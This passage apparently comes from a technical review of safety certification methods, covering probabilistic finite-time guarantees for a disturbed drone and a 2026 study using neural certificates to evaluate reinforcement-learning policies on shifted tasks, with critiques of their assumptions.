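and m is the number of adjustable coefficients. With confidence 1 − δ, the condition then holds at each step with probability at least 1 − ε, so the system reaches the core with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. With ε = 0.03, δ = 0.001 and 16 coefficients, this takes 1,528 samples. The guaranteed probability is 97% for K = 1, 86% for K = 5 and 63% for K = 15.

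In the first example, the core covers 10% of the safe region. The method certified about 86% of the region on average, but only 43% with a safety probability of at least 0.8. An earlier method, from *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026), certified the whole region, but its guarantee covers only a fixed number of steps and weakens with each step. With ε = 0.03, the guaranteed safety probability falls to about 5% after 100 steps.

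Both methods assume that the operator knows exactly how the system responds to each disturbance. The newer one also requires the operator to know the full range of possible disturbances, though not their frequencies. If the real wind can be stronger than the assumed maximum, a gust may push the drone out of the core, and the operator cannot detect this risk from data collected on calmer days. The implementation also requires polynomial dynamics, which rules out most neural-network policies unless the operator first approximates them with polynomials.

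### Policies that face new tasks

An operator may also want to know whether a policy will still reach its target when the task changes. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, study families of similar tasks, such as driving a car around an obstacle when the start and the goal both move one unit to the left each time. They train a neural network on demonstrations from the first few tasks. Its output should

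- be zero or more in safe states,
- fall along each successful demonstration until the car reaches the goal,
- fall from one task to the next, and
- be negative in unsafe states.

They then run each agent on new tasks and count how often its path violates these conditions.

Agents with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks (15 for the car and six for each of two robot arms). Part of this correlation follows from the scoring, because every step after a collision counts as a violation. Most agents did badly when there were obstacles, with violations in over 90% of steps in some runs. The operator has to run the agent on the new tasks to count violations, and those runs already show whether it reaches the safe state, so the certificate only adds an indication of where the agent went wrong.

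The assumptions are also restrictive. Actions must have deterministic effects, and the demonstrations come from a planner that can already solve the training tasks. The theorem proves only that the successful demonstrations reach their goals. For a new task, the network's output is an extrapolation from those demonstrations. An agent that has to take a detour may also violate the conditions and still reach its goal.
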